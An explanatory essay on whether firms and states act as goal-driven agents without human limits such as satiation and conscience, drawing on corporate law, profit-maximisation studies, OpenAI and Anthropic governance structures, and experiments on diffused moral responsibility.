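# Firms and States as Goal-Driven Agents Without Human Satiation or Conscience

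## What does it mean to call a firm or a state a goal-driven agent?

Firms and states are organisations, with roles and decision procedures that outlast the people in them. Economists usually model a firm as an agent that pursues profit. The "realist" school of international relations similarly models a state as an agent with its own objectives, above all security. Some firms and states have lasted for centuries, and the largest command far more money and force than any individual.

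Many very clever people hold little power, perhaps partly because they never tried hard to get it. They may have wanted other things, had enough already, or thought it wrong to do what getting more would have required, and in time they grew tired and died. If that explanation is right, an agent of ordinary ability without those restraints might gain much more power than a brilliant person who had them. Nobody can run this experiment on human beings, but people have created firms and states to seek profit or security and supplied them with staff, money and time. The history of these organizations is the closest thing to a test, including of what AI agents with persistent goals would do. It is a test only if a firm or state is really an agent, rather than just a group of people under one name.

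### Agents and group agents

A goal-driven agent is anything that forms a picture of its situation and acts, fairly reliably, to bring about some outcome. In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) gives three conditions for agency: an agent has beliefs, which represent how things are; it has goals, which represent how it would like things to be; and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A thermostat barely meets these conditions, since it registers the temperature of a room, holds a target temperature and switches the heating to close the gap. Human beings go well beyond them, because they also have hopes, fears and a capacity to judge their own conduct. The conditions don't require feelings or a single body.

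A group agent is an organisation whose procedures give it beliefs and goals that need not match those of any one member. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) argued that such agents exist over and above their members, and that this is not mysterious. Most collections of people are not group agents. Pedestrians caught in a stampede have no common procedure for deciding anything. Villagers who cooperate to provide a public good act together, but each still decides and acts individually.

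Talk of what a group believes is not always shorthand for what its members believe, though it is natural to object that it is. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that calling the industrial working class determined to resist a law only means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it. That seems right for a social class, but it can be wrong for a body with a decision procedure, as List shows with an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager.

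Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Legally, the defendant is liable if and only if he or she did the act in question, the contract prohibited that act, and the contract was valid. The judges think as follows.

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant do the act? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
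| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | No | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, since each finds one condition unmet and therefore no liability. But the majority column is inconsistent, because two of the three judges affirm each condition for liability while all three deny liability. If the court adopts the majority view on each question, its opinions cannot all be true.

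So the court needs a further rule. It could vote on the three conditions and derive the verdict from them, which lawyers and philosophers call the premise-based procedure. The verdict is then "liable", although no judge believes the defendant is liable. If the court instead votes on liability alone, it finds for the defendant but has no agreed reason to give, because a majority rejects each possible ground for that verdict. More generally, List reports that no democratically organised group that wants consistent judgments on several logically connected questions can be sure of following its majority on all of them.

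The same can happen in a boardroom. Suppose a company's policy is to close a plant if demand has gone for good, the plant cannot be converted, and closure would save money. Three directors might each reject a different condition, so each would keep the plant open. But each condition would still have a two-to-one majority, so a board that voted condition by condition would close it. An organisation can therefore act on a view that none of its members holds. The example does not show that this is common. Many boards vote only on the final resolution, or defer to a chief executive whose opinions then become the company's.

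List's other argument starts from how social scientists explain behaviour. Economists explain what a firm does by its goals and its beliefs about its market, and game theorists during the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players with objectives, and with beliefs about each other. List argues that if such explanations need goals and beliefs, there is a provisional case for taking those goals and beliefs to be real, just as physicists take electromagnetic fields to be real. List later adds in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. This comparison relies on theories that List admits are somewhat simplistic, and whether firms do maximise profit is disputed. But a firm that pursued growth or its own survival instead would still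 be an agent, with a different goal.

### What the law gives a firm

A firm has more power than a debating society, though both have decision procedures, because the firm also has property, can commit itself to others, and can last a long time. It gets much of this from the law. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, find that almost all large businesses in market economies take a legal form with the same five features: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management by a board, and ownership by investors.

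Legal personality means that the firm itself can own things, make contracts through authorised people, and sue and be sued in its own name. It rests on what Armour and colleagues call entity shielding, which protects the firm's assets from its owners' personal creditors. A priority rule gives the firm's creditors first claim on those assets, and a bar on withdrawal prevents shareholders and their creditors from taking out a share of them at will. If someone who owns a tenth of a shipping company goes bankrupt, the creditors can take the shares and sell them, but they cannot take a tenth of the ships. Partnerships usually have the priority rule without the bar on withdrawal, so one partner's departure or debts can force a partial liquidation.

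Limited liability, conversely, protects shareholders' own property from the firm's creditors, so shareholders can lose no more than they invested. This makes it safe to hold small stakes in many firms without watching them closely. Limited liability did not become standard for English joint-stock companies until the middle of the nineteenth century, and shareholders in California were personally liable for corporate debts until 1931. Armour and colleagues defend its use against lenders and suppliers, who can adjust their terms, but doubt that it is justified against people whom the firm injures and who never agreed to any terms.

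Corporations can also exist perpetually. The Delaware Code, under which many large US companies are incorporated, gives every corporation "perpetual succession" under its own name unless its certificate of incorporation sets a limit. The classic account of what this does is Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, an 1819 US Supreme Court decision. The British Crown had chartered the college in 1769, and New Hampshire's legislature later enlarged its board of trustees and placed over them a board of overseers, most of whom the state's executive would appoint. Marshall held that the charter was a contract and that the state could not impair it. In his view, the main use of incorporation is to let a changing succession of people pursue one object "like one immortal being". The college's purpose still bound the state fifty years after the charter, even though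 the donors no longer had any interest in the property and no student had a vested interest in the college.

Few business charters fix a purpose so firmly. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a company state that its purpose is "any lawful act or activity", with no mention of profit. If a firm has a goal, it must come largely from the people who run the firm and the pressures on them. Those people are mostly not its owners. Under the same law, a board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do, unless the law or the company's own certificate provides otherwise. Shareholders can sell to strangers on an exchange and may never meet a director. This separation of owners from managers creates an agency problem, a gap between what an organisation's owners or citizens want and what the people acting for them do.

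### The same parts in a state

A state has no shareholders, but it has its own means of doing each of these jobs. Offices take the place of the board and its managers. The power to sign a law or command a fleet belongs to the office, and a president or minister who leaves it loses that power the same day. Taxation supplies the money. In a well-ordered state, this money belongs to the treasury and not to the ruler, and it is harder to withdraw than an investment because taxpayers have no shares to sell. An army and a police force let the state act against resistance, whereas a firm has to ask a court to enforce its contracts, and the court ultimately relies on the state's force.

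Rules of succession, whether by election, inheritance or party appointment, let a state continue after any ruler dies. Its commitments can survive even a revolution. Marshall treated New Hampshire as having taken over the Crown's rights and obligations under the Dartmouth charter after American independence.

A state fits the description less closely than a firm in one respect, because it has no single measure of success comparable to profit. Its security, its citizens' prosperity and its rulers' ambitions can conflict. On List's account, a state can be an agent despite internal disagreement, so long as its overall conduct makes most sense as the pursuit of goals. A state in civil war may not meet that condition.

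### Which restraints can an organisation lack?

The internal restraints are the features of a person that limit the pursuit of power from within: satiation, conscience, fear, fatigue and a short life. Satiation is the point at which more of a good no longer adds enough value to be worth pursuing. An organisation can avoid a short life through perpetual succession, which lets it outlast its members, and it can largely avoid fatigue by replacing tired staff. It can lack satiation if its goal, such as profit, has no stopping point, though it may still satisfice, that is, stop at an outcome that is good enough. It is harder to say whether an organisation lacks fear and conscience. List argues that organisations have no subjective experience, because they lack the dense internal feedback that goes with consciousness in the human brain. If so, a company cannot feel dread or guilt. But its conduct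 may depend less on feeling than on whether it has something that functions as a conscience, and List sees no reason why an organisation could not have procedures for judging its own acts right or wrong and for following those judgments. Whether it has them depends on its design. Most of the restraints can also act through an organisation's members. An engineer may refuse to sign a certificate, a director may fear prison, a founder who is rich enough may lose interest, and a worn-out minister may let a plan drop. Members' short lives are the least likely to restrain an organisation, because succession replaces those who die, although some projects do end with their founders.

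### The firm as a web of contracts

Some economists would reject calling a firm or a state a goal-driven agent. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, describe the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. Owners, managers, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers all pursue their own ends, and what people call the firm's behaviour is the balance that results. Markets behave in the same way, and hardly anyone attributes intentions to the wheat market. Jensen and Meckling apply this description to most organisations, including universities, cities, states and the US federal government.

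In this picture, only people maximise anything. A hired manager will not always act in the owners' interest, so the owners pay to monitor the manager, the manager may pay to guarantee good conduct, and the owners still bear some loss. Jensen and Meckling call the sum of these the agency costs. On this view, a firm can appear to seek profit half-heartedly because nobody in it is seeking the firm's profit as such.

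The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, sets this contractual theory beside two rivals, one that treats the corporation as a creation of the state and one that gives it some independent reality. Chesterman also observes that corporations are made up of humans, and that their decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders. That must be true in a causal sense, but as the three judges show, tracing a decision to people does not always identify someone who wanted the result. It does not always identify someone to blame either. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, yet, as List recounts, the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. The sinking is weaker evidence for group agency than it may seem,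 because it shows an organisation causing something that no member intended rather than pursuing a goal.

Armour and colleagues use legal arguments to amend the contractual view. They call the firm a nexus *for* contracts, because it is the party with which everyone else contracts, and argue that private agreements could not readily produce entity shielding. Every owner would need a clause in every contract with a personal creditor, ranking that creditor behind the firm's creditors. An owner who left the clause out would face little penalty, because the owner's promise to include it would not bind a creditor who had never agreed to it. So a firm is more than a set of contracts, but this does not show that it is an agent, since a protected pool of property has no beliefs.

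Unlike a wheat market, the board in the voting example has to make its judgments consistent with one another, because the firm acts on them as a set. Jensen and Meckling could answer that the board's procedure is just another term in the contracts that make up the firm. That may well be true, but a firm made of contracts could still be an agent, just as a person still acts even though their actions depend entirely on nerves and muscles. How far a particular firm works as one agent would then be a question of fact about that firm, and the answer could differ between a tightly run manufacturer and a loose alliance of traders.

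If Jensen and Meckling are still right, the comparison is much weaker. Every party to the contracts is a human being who gets tired, has a conscience and will die, so the record of firms and states would contain no case of a goal pursued without internal restraints. A company might stop expanding only because its managers liked a quiet life. A company that never stopped would show that contracts and competition can steadily push people with ordinary scruples in a direction few of them chose. It would not show what happens without a conscience, because everyone who signed the contracts had one. We would have to look for the explanation in the terms of those contracts, not in the character of the firm.

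## Do firms actually maximise profit?

A firm maximises profit if it does whatever will earn its owners the most money over time. Economists usually assume that firms behave this way. If they do, firms have pursued one goal as single-mindedly as anything people have built, and their history is a good guide to how an agent with a single goal behaves. Their history is a worse guide if managers mostly use firms to get other things they want, such as an easy life or a large staff.

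### Survival without a plan

Managers rarely describe themselves as calculating the most profitable price or output, and they may not need to. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that competition could produce much of the same result without that calculation. He began with the problem that managers facing uncertainty cannot know which plan will maximise profit. Suppose one plan will either earn $10 million or lose $4 million, with equal chances, while another will earn about $2 million whatever happens. The risky plan has the higher average, $3 million, but it could easily turn out worse. A manager can prefer one plan to the other without knowing which will earn more. Alchian thought that simply choosing the higher average, as many economists would recommend, ignored the risk that made the choice difficult.

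The alternative is a kind of natural selection. Firms try different things, for good reasons, bad reasons or no reason. Those that lose money eventually disappear, and those that make money survive and grow. Most of the remaining firms will be ones whose practices happened to suit the conditions, whether or not anyone inside them understood why. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. An economist who knew where the stations were could predict which road would still have traffic. If the stations moved to another road, the traffic would move there too, even if no driver changed route.

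Selection among firms lets economists predict what firms will do without assuming that managers calculate. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that they have not adjusted their workforce. Firms that already used less labour for each machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour than before. Imitation also helps, because firms copy what successful rivals have in common, such as a customary mark-up, and some copy badly and find an improvement by accident.

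But a firm can survive without maximising profit. It only has to earn a profit, which means doing better than its actual rivals, and as Alchian observed, the fastest runner wins the race even if all the runners loaf. Trial and error need not lead to the best practice either, because a firm may have to do worse before it can do better. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock and never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down. Luck may also explain much of a firm's long survival. In an example Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So we can't tell whether a firm that has lasted a century was well run without knowing how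 many others started.

According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's idea, mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation, while evolutionary economists welcome it as a revival of their own approach. Milton Friedman took the mainstream view in a 1953 essay on method, arguing that competition leaves firms behaving *as if* they maximised their expected returns. This goes further than Alchian did, because selection among mediocre firms leaves only the best of them, which may not maximise profit.

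### Pay, takeovers and the courts

Selection can also be slow. A firm with a famous brand or few rivals may survive poor management for decades, so shareholders need more direct ways to make managers pursue profit.

One way to get managers to maximise profit is to pay them for it. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large US public companies in which 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent of the firm. An executive who owns 1 percent and wastes $10 million on a grand headquarters bears only $100,000 of the loss and still enjoys the building. Boards therefore give executives shares and options, so that they gain when shareholders do. In 1990 Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated that the link was still weak, with chief executives' wealth changing by about $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. Share-based pay has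 grown a great deal since then. But executives also influence the boards that set their pay, and Bebchuk and Fried argued in 2003 that some pay arrangements are part of the agency problem they are supposed to solve.

Takeovers are a harsher remedy. If managers run a company badly, its share price falls below what the company could be worth under better managers. An outsider can then buy control, replace the managers and profit from the rise in the company's value. The threat of a takeover may be enough to discipline managers whose companies never receive a bid.

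The law also pushes directors towards profit, though less firmly than people often suppose. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), the Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued after Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends despite a very large surplus. Ford wanted to expand production and cut car prices, and spoke of spreading the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. It let the expansion go ahead, however, because the judges did not consider themselves business experts.

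A Delaware court took a similar view in *eBay v. Newmark* in 2010. The two men who controlled Craigslist, a website that ran most classified advertisements for free, wanted to protect its public-service culture from eBay, which owned about 28 percent. They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would have diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. The court struck the plan down, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy that openly aimed not to maximise the company's value for stockholders. The ruling did not oblige Craigslist to charge for its free advertisements.

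In ordinary cases the business judgment rule protects directors. Courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company, and a shareholder who disagrees has to overcome that presumption. In 1968, for example, an Illinois court refused to make the Chicago Cubs install lights for night baseball, although a minority shareholder argued that daytime games were losing the team money. The majority owner, Philip Wrigley, allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The judges accepted that a good neighbourhood might benefit the team in the long run. Directors can defend almost any generous or cautious policy by pointing to a long-run benefit of this kind. Ford and the owners of Craigslist had made this defence harder for themselves by saying openly that they were aiming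 at something other than profit for shareholders.

### Good enough, and too big

Critics of the maximising firm disagree about what managers do instead. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term satisficing in the 1950s, thought that mainly limited knowledge and attention kept firms from maximising. Someone selling a house cannot see every future offer, so they settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it. A firm might likewise look for a 10 percent return and stop searching once it finds one. In Simon's account, though, people raise their standard when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are not. A satisficing firm may therefore never reach satiation, or even stay satisfied for long.

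In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition whose members want different things. Sales staff want low prices and plenty of stock, production managers want long, steady runs, and shareholders want dividends. The coalition seldom settles these conflicts but deals with them one at a time, perhaps cutting stock this quarter and soothing angry customers the next. It also builds up "slack", meaning pay, staff and comforts beyond what is needed to keep each member in the coalition. In a bad year, managers save money by cutting this slack. If firms work this way, profit is a target they have to meet, and much of what they earn above it goes to the people inside.

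In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986), Jensen argued that managers may pursue too much growth when a firm has more cash than it can invest profitably. Paying out the cash would benefit shareholders but shrink the resources under the managers' control, and managers often gain pay and status from running a larger firm. Jensen's main example was the US oil industry, which kept spending heavily on exploration despite poor returns and bought businesses it knew little about. Mobil bought the owner of a department-store chain, and Exxon bought a maker of electric motors. Jensen recommended debt because skipping an interest payment risks bankruptcy, which deters managers more than the complaints that usually follow a skipped dividend.

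These theories matter to the comparison with other agents because they imply different things about how much power firms seek. A firm whose manager wants a quiet life expands less than a profit-maximising firm would, while one run by an empire builder expands more.

### What managers did when states protected them

Bertrand and Mullainathan inferred what managers want from what they did after the threat of takeover eased. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty US states passed "business combination" laws. If a raider bought a large stake without the board's approval, these laws blocked mergers, asset sales and similar deals between the raider and the company for three to five years. Many raiders of the 1980s borrowed heavily and repaid their lenders by selling parts of the target, so the laws made hostile takeovers much harder to finance.

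Comparing protected and unprotected firms directly would be misleading if the states that passed takeover laws also had unusual economies. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided this problem by using the fact that a US state's takeover law covers firms incorporated there, wherever their factories are. For example, a New York factory owned by a Delaware corporation faces much the same local economy as one owned by a Californian corporation, but only the first gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared such changes across manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995, using about 224,000 yearly observations.

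| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1 percent |
| White-collar wages | Up about 4 percent |
| Chance that a firm closes or sells a plant in a given year | Down about 2 percentage points, from about 9 percent |
| Chance that a plant is newly built or bought in a given year | Down about 2 percentage points, from 6 to 7 percent |
| Overall size of the firm | No clear change |

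Productivity also fell, and the return on capital dropped by nearly 1 percent. Managers seem to have avoided hard decisions about both closing and opening plants. Closing a plant means layoffs and perhaps a fight with a union, while opening one means finding a good project and learning to run it. Higher wages may have helped them avoid conflict with staff. The only sign of empire building was in head offices and similar sites, where employment rose by roughly a tenth. These findings do not refute Jensen, since oil executives with spare cash may differ from the average manager. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that studies of acquisitions find more empire builders because they look at the managers who make acquisitions.

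The design is clever, but protected firms were opening unusually many plants in the year before the laws passed, which makes the later fall harder to interpret. Earlier researchers had also disagreed about whether the laws reduced takeovers at all. In *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018), Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry re-examined nine studies that relied on these laws, and found that the conclusions changed substantially once they accounted for court rulings, other takeover laws and the defences that firms already had.

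Competition seems to limit how much of this managers can get away with. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, studied the same laws and found that protected firms' operating performance fell by about 1.5 percentage points in the most concentrated fifth of industries, where their wages and overheads also rose. In highly competitive industries the effect was close to zero. This roughly fits Alchian's argument, since a firm with strong rivals cannot spend much on its managers' comfort and survive.

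### The price of soup

Even firms under pressure can miss out on profits for years. A shop makes more profit by charging more where customers are less sensitive to price. In the simplest model, the most profitable price is the cost of one more unit multiplied by *e*/(*e* − 1), where *e* is the percentage fall in sales that follows a 1 percent rise in price. If a can of soup costs a chain $2, the most profitable price is $3 in a town where *e* is 3 and $4 in a town where *e* is 2. Charging the same price in both towns gives up some profit.

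In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow used scanner data to test whether retailers maximise profit. Most food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although customers' incomes and local competition varied widely. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated how sensitive sales were to price in each store, calculated the most profitable prices, and found that the median chain was giving up about $16 million in profit a year.

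People in the industry mentioned inertia and a fear that different prices would damage the brand. If shoppers do resent paying more than people in the next town, some of that $16 million may be the cost of keeping their goodwill, and the chains may be closer to maximising profit than they look. Differences in average prices *between* chains were also broadly in line with the most profitable prices. The chains seem to have got the general level about right without making finer adjustments, as a satisficer would.

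### Writing another aim into the charter

Some founders don't want their firm to maximise profit and have tried to make this legally binding. They usually do so by forming a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. This gives directors a defence that Craigslist lacked. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor who gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. A benefit corporation's directors could have weighed the public interest as well.

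However, the duty to balance is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over it, and directors meet it if they are informed and disinterested and some sensible person would approve their decision. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the AI company added a trust to its structure partly because benefit-corporation status lets directors consider other people's interests without making them accountable to those people.

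OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has gone further on paper. Its for-profit arm began in 2019 with a cap on investors' returns, set at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the for-profit arm. The cap was an attempt to give a firm something like a satiation point, though a very high one. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares and turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still controls (Fortune, 2025).

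The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change after winning several conditions. The nonprofit alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that it would keep control of the board even if it sold its 26 percent stake. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This is much stricter than ordinary balancing, but the directors judge what counts as a safety issue, and most commercial decisions fall outside the rule.

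Most of the people who would enforce the mission also run the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board. A year later, critics at *OpenAI Report Card* counted two such directors out of eleven. Not For Private Gain, another group of critics, calls the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Pressure from investors may grow, because OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*).

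Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to list its shares, under a structure that gives its directors even stronger protection from shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board, and the trust's share never expires. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which elects the remaining directors. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that new share issues cannot dilute the founders' vote, which lapses only once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

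These voting rights are binding, and ordinary shareholders cannot replace the board or sell the company over its objections. Anthropic's directors are therefore safer from a raider than the managers Bertrand and Mullainathan studied. This protection allows directors to put the mission first, but they could also use it to pursue growth or avoid trouble. The founders still have a financial stake of about 240 million ordinary shares each, though they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The trust can replace most of the directors but has no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes. For one designated seat, the board can reject the trust's nominee and put the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing.

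Nobody yet knows how either structure will work when pursuing the mission becomes expensive. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told the Associated Press that this would be the real test, and wondered whether competition from less cautious rivals would lead both companies to loosen their safeguards. Publicly traded benefit corporations such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker offer little guidance, because they are far smaller and would gain much less by abandoning their stated purpose.

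### How steadily firms pursue profit

Firms fall well short of maximising profit. The studies of takeover laws probably understate the shortfall, because they measure only how much managers relaxed when pressure eased, and those managers were presumably not maximising profit before. Yet firms still pursue profit more steadily than most people pursue anything. Someone who wants to be rich may lose interest for a decade after a divorce. A firm draws up accounts every year, its board can replace a chief executive who loses interest, and it will eventually close if it keeps losing money. Much of this steadiness comes from outside pressure, and when that pressure weakens, managers act more on their own preferences. On the evidence of the takeover laws, the average manager wanted higher wages for staff and fewer difficult decisions, but did not much want a larger firm.

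## What happens to satiation and conscience when people act through an organisation?

A manager who wants a quiet life brings a human limit into the firm. Nearly everyone in a company can also feel guilty, and most people could eventually earn enough, but these limits may restrain the firm less because people face different choices inside an organisation. They may do only part of a harmful act, or know that a colleague will do it if they refuse, and the firm does not stop when one of them has had enough.

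### Doing part of a harmful act

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. In the standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the highest voltage. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only helped with the test, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Fewer volunteers continued when they were closer to the victim. With the victim in the same room, 16 of 40 reached the highest voltage, and 12 of 40 did when they had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate. Some volunteers later said they had guessed that the shocks were fake, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, though guessing would not obviously explain the differences between versions.

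Large firms often both divide responsibility and distance decision-makers from the people they affect. In a chain of care homes, for example, the nurses see the residents every day but work within a staffing budget set by someone who may never meet a resident.

### When refusing seems to change nothing

An organisation can also give members reason to think that their own refusal would be useless. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* with 252 people, mostly students, in Bonn. In one version, each person chose alone whether to take €10 and have a mouse gassed, or get nothing and let it live. In the other, people chose in groups of eight without seeing one another's choices, and if even one of them took the money, all eight mice died. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, but participants learnt this only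 afterwards.

When people chose alone, 46.0 percent took the money and 46 percent of the mice died. In groups, every mouse died, although the share of people who took the money was only modestly higher, at 58.6 percent.

Decent people might take the money because refusing it may not save the mice. Suppose someone regards the deaths of eight mice as a loss worth €40. If the choice were theirs alone, they would refuse €10. In a group, refusing saves the mice only if the other seven people refuse too. If the chance of that is *p*, refusing avoids an expected loss of €40 × *p*, which is less than €10 whenever *p* is below a quarter. In general, a person who cares only about consequences takes the money if they value the loss at no more than €10/*p*. Each person who does so lowers *p* for everyone else, which gives people with stronger scruples a reason to take it too.

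With 41.4 percent refusing, the chance that seven other people would all refuse was only about 1 in 500. Yet about half of the participants put this chance above 10 percent, so they might have behaved worse if they had known the odds. Falk and colleagues also found that 17.9 percent of participants who were certain that refusing would save nothing still refused.

In a firm, a manager more often asks one person, and then another if the first refuses, than has eight people choose at the same moment. Andrew Fastow was the finance chief of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after concealing huge losses. In an interview that Falk and colleagues quote, Fastow said that if he had refused to go on, the company would have found another finance chief, though he added that this did not excuse him.

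In the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, someone did refuse. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, would not sign the company's recommendation to launch, so a vice president at its plant in Utah signed instead. The seals failed and seven astronauts died. McDonald acted on his conscience, but the company needed only one signature and could get it from someone else.

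Replacement can also happen gradually, through the people a firm attracts. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber found that jobs people regard as immoral pay more, and that people with weaker moral concerns are more willing to take them. Such a firm therefore has to pay higher wages because some people object to the work, but it can carry on if enough applicants have few objections.

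### Getting someone else to do it

People can also avoid making a selfish decision themselves by hiring someone to make it for them. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others could hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Agents earned more by attracting clients, who could switch to another agent if theirs gave too much away. Clients could therefore get selfish decisions without asking for them, by rehiring the agents who left them with more money.

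Delegation also protects people from other people's anger. In a Zurich experiment reported in *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had groups of four players divide 20 points. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair one that gave the first two players 9 each and the other two 1 each. The first player could also leave the choice to the second, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the remaining two could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from other players. First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96.

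When the other players could punish them, 56 percent of first players delegated the choice to a deputy, compared with 17 percent when punishment was impossible. The groups were small, with about 35 first players in each, but the difference is large and suggests that these players delegated mainly because they feared punishment. When nobody could punish them, two-thirds chose the unfair split themselves, so few seem to have needed a deputy to ease their conscience.

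Some firms sell this protection openly. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that offered companies interim executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that nobody would resent the permanent leader who followed.

### Competing on behalf of a group

People may also behave worse because they are trying to be good colleagues. Psychologists have studied this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both compete than if both cooperate. In one version, each side gets 60 credits if both cooperate and 40 if both compete. If only one competes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons from similar games in *Beyond the Group Mind*. They found that groups generally compete more than individuals do, and attributed this to greater fear and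 greed between groups.

People may compete more even when they only believe they belong to a group. In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, Wildschut and Insko (2025) had 398 British students play one round of a game. They told half the students that they belonged to a group of about ten, whose majority vote would decide its move. These students never talked to their supposed group, and each stood to earn the same as a student playing alone. Of the group members, 74 percent competed, compared with 63 percent of the individuals. Group members also trusted the other side less and cared more about beating it. The overall difference only just reached statistical significance, but it agrees with the earlier review.

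Conscience may even strengthen the tendency of groups to compete more than individuals. According to Wildschut and Insko, people who are prone to guilt compete less than others when they act for themselves, but more than others when they act for a group and have its members' welfare in mind. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, making people answer for their choices also widened the gap between groups and individuals, because it enforced loyalty to the group. A manager may feel guilty about misleading a regulator to save colleagues' jobs, but might feel guiltier about letting the colleagues lose them.

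### Do markets make people worse?

Firms also spend much of their time buying and selling, which could weaken conscience in another way. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in *Morals and Markets* (2013) with the same choice between money and a mouse. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46 percent accepted €10 and let the mouse die. These seem to be the same 124 people who chose alone in the study of groups of eight, so the two findings are not independent. In the market version, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72 percent of the 36 sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 percent were willing to trade and sellers asked about €5, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013).

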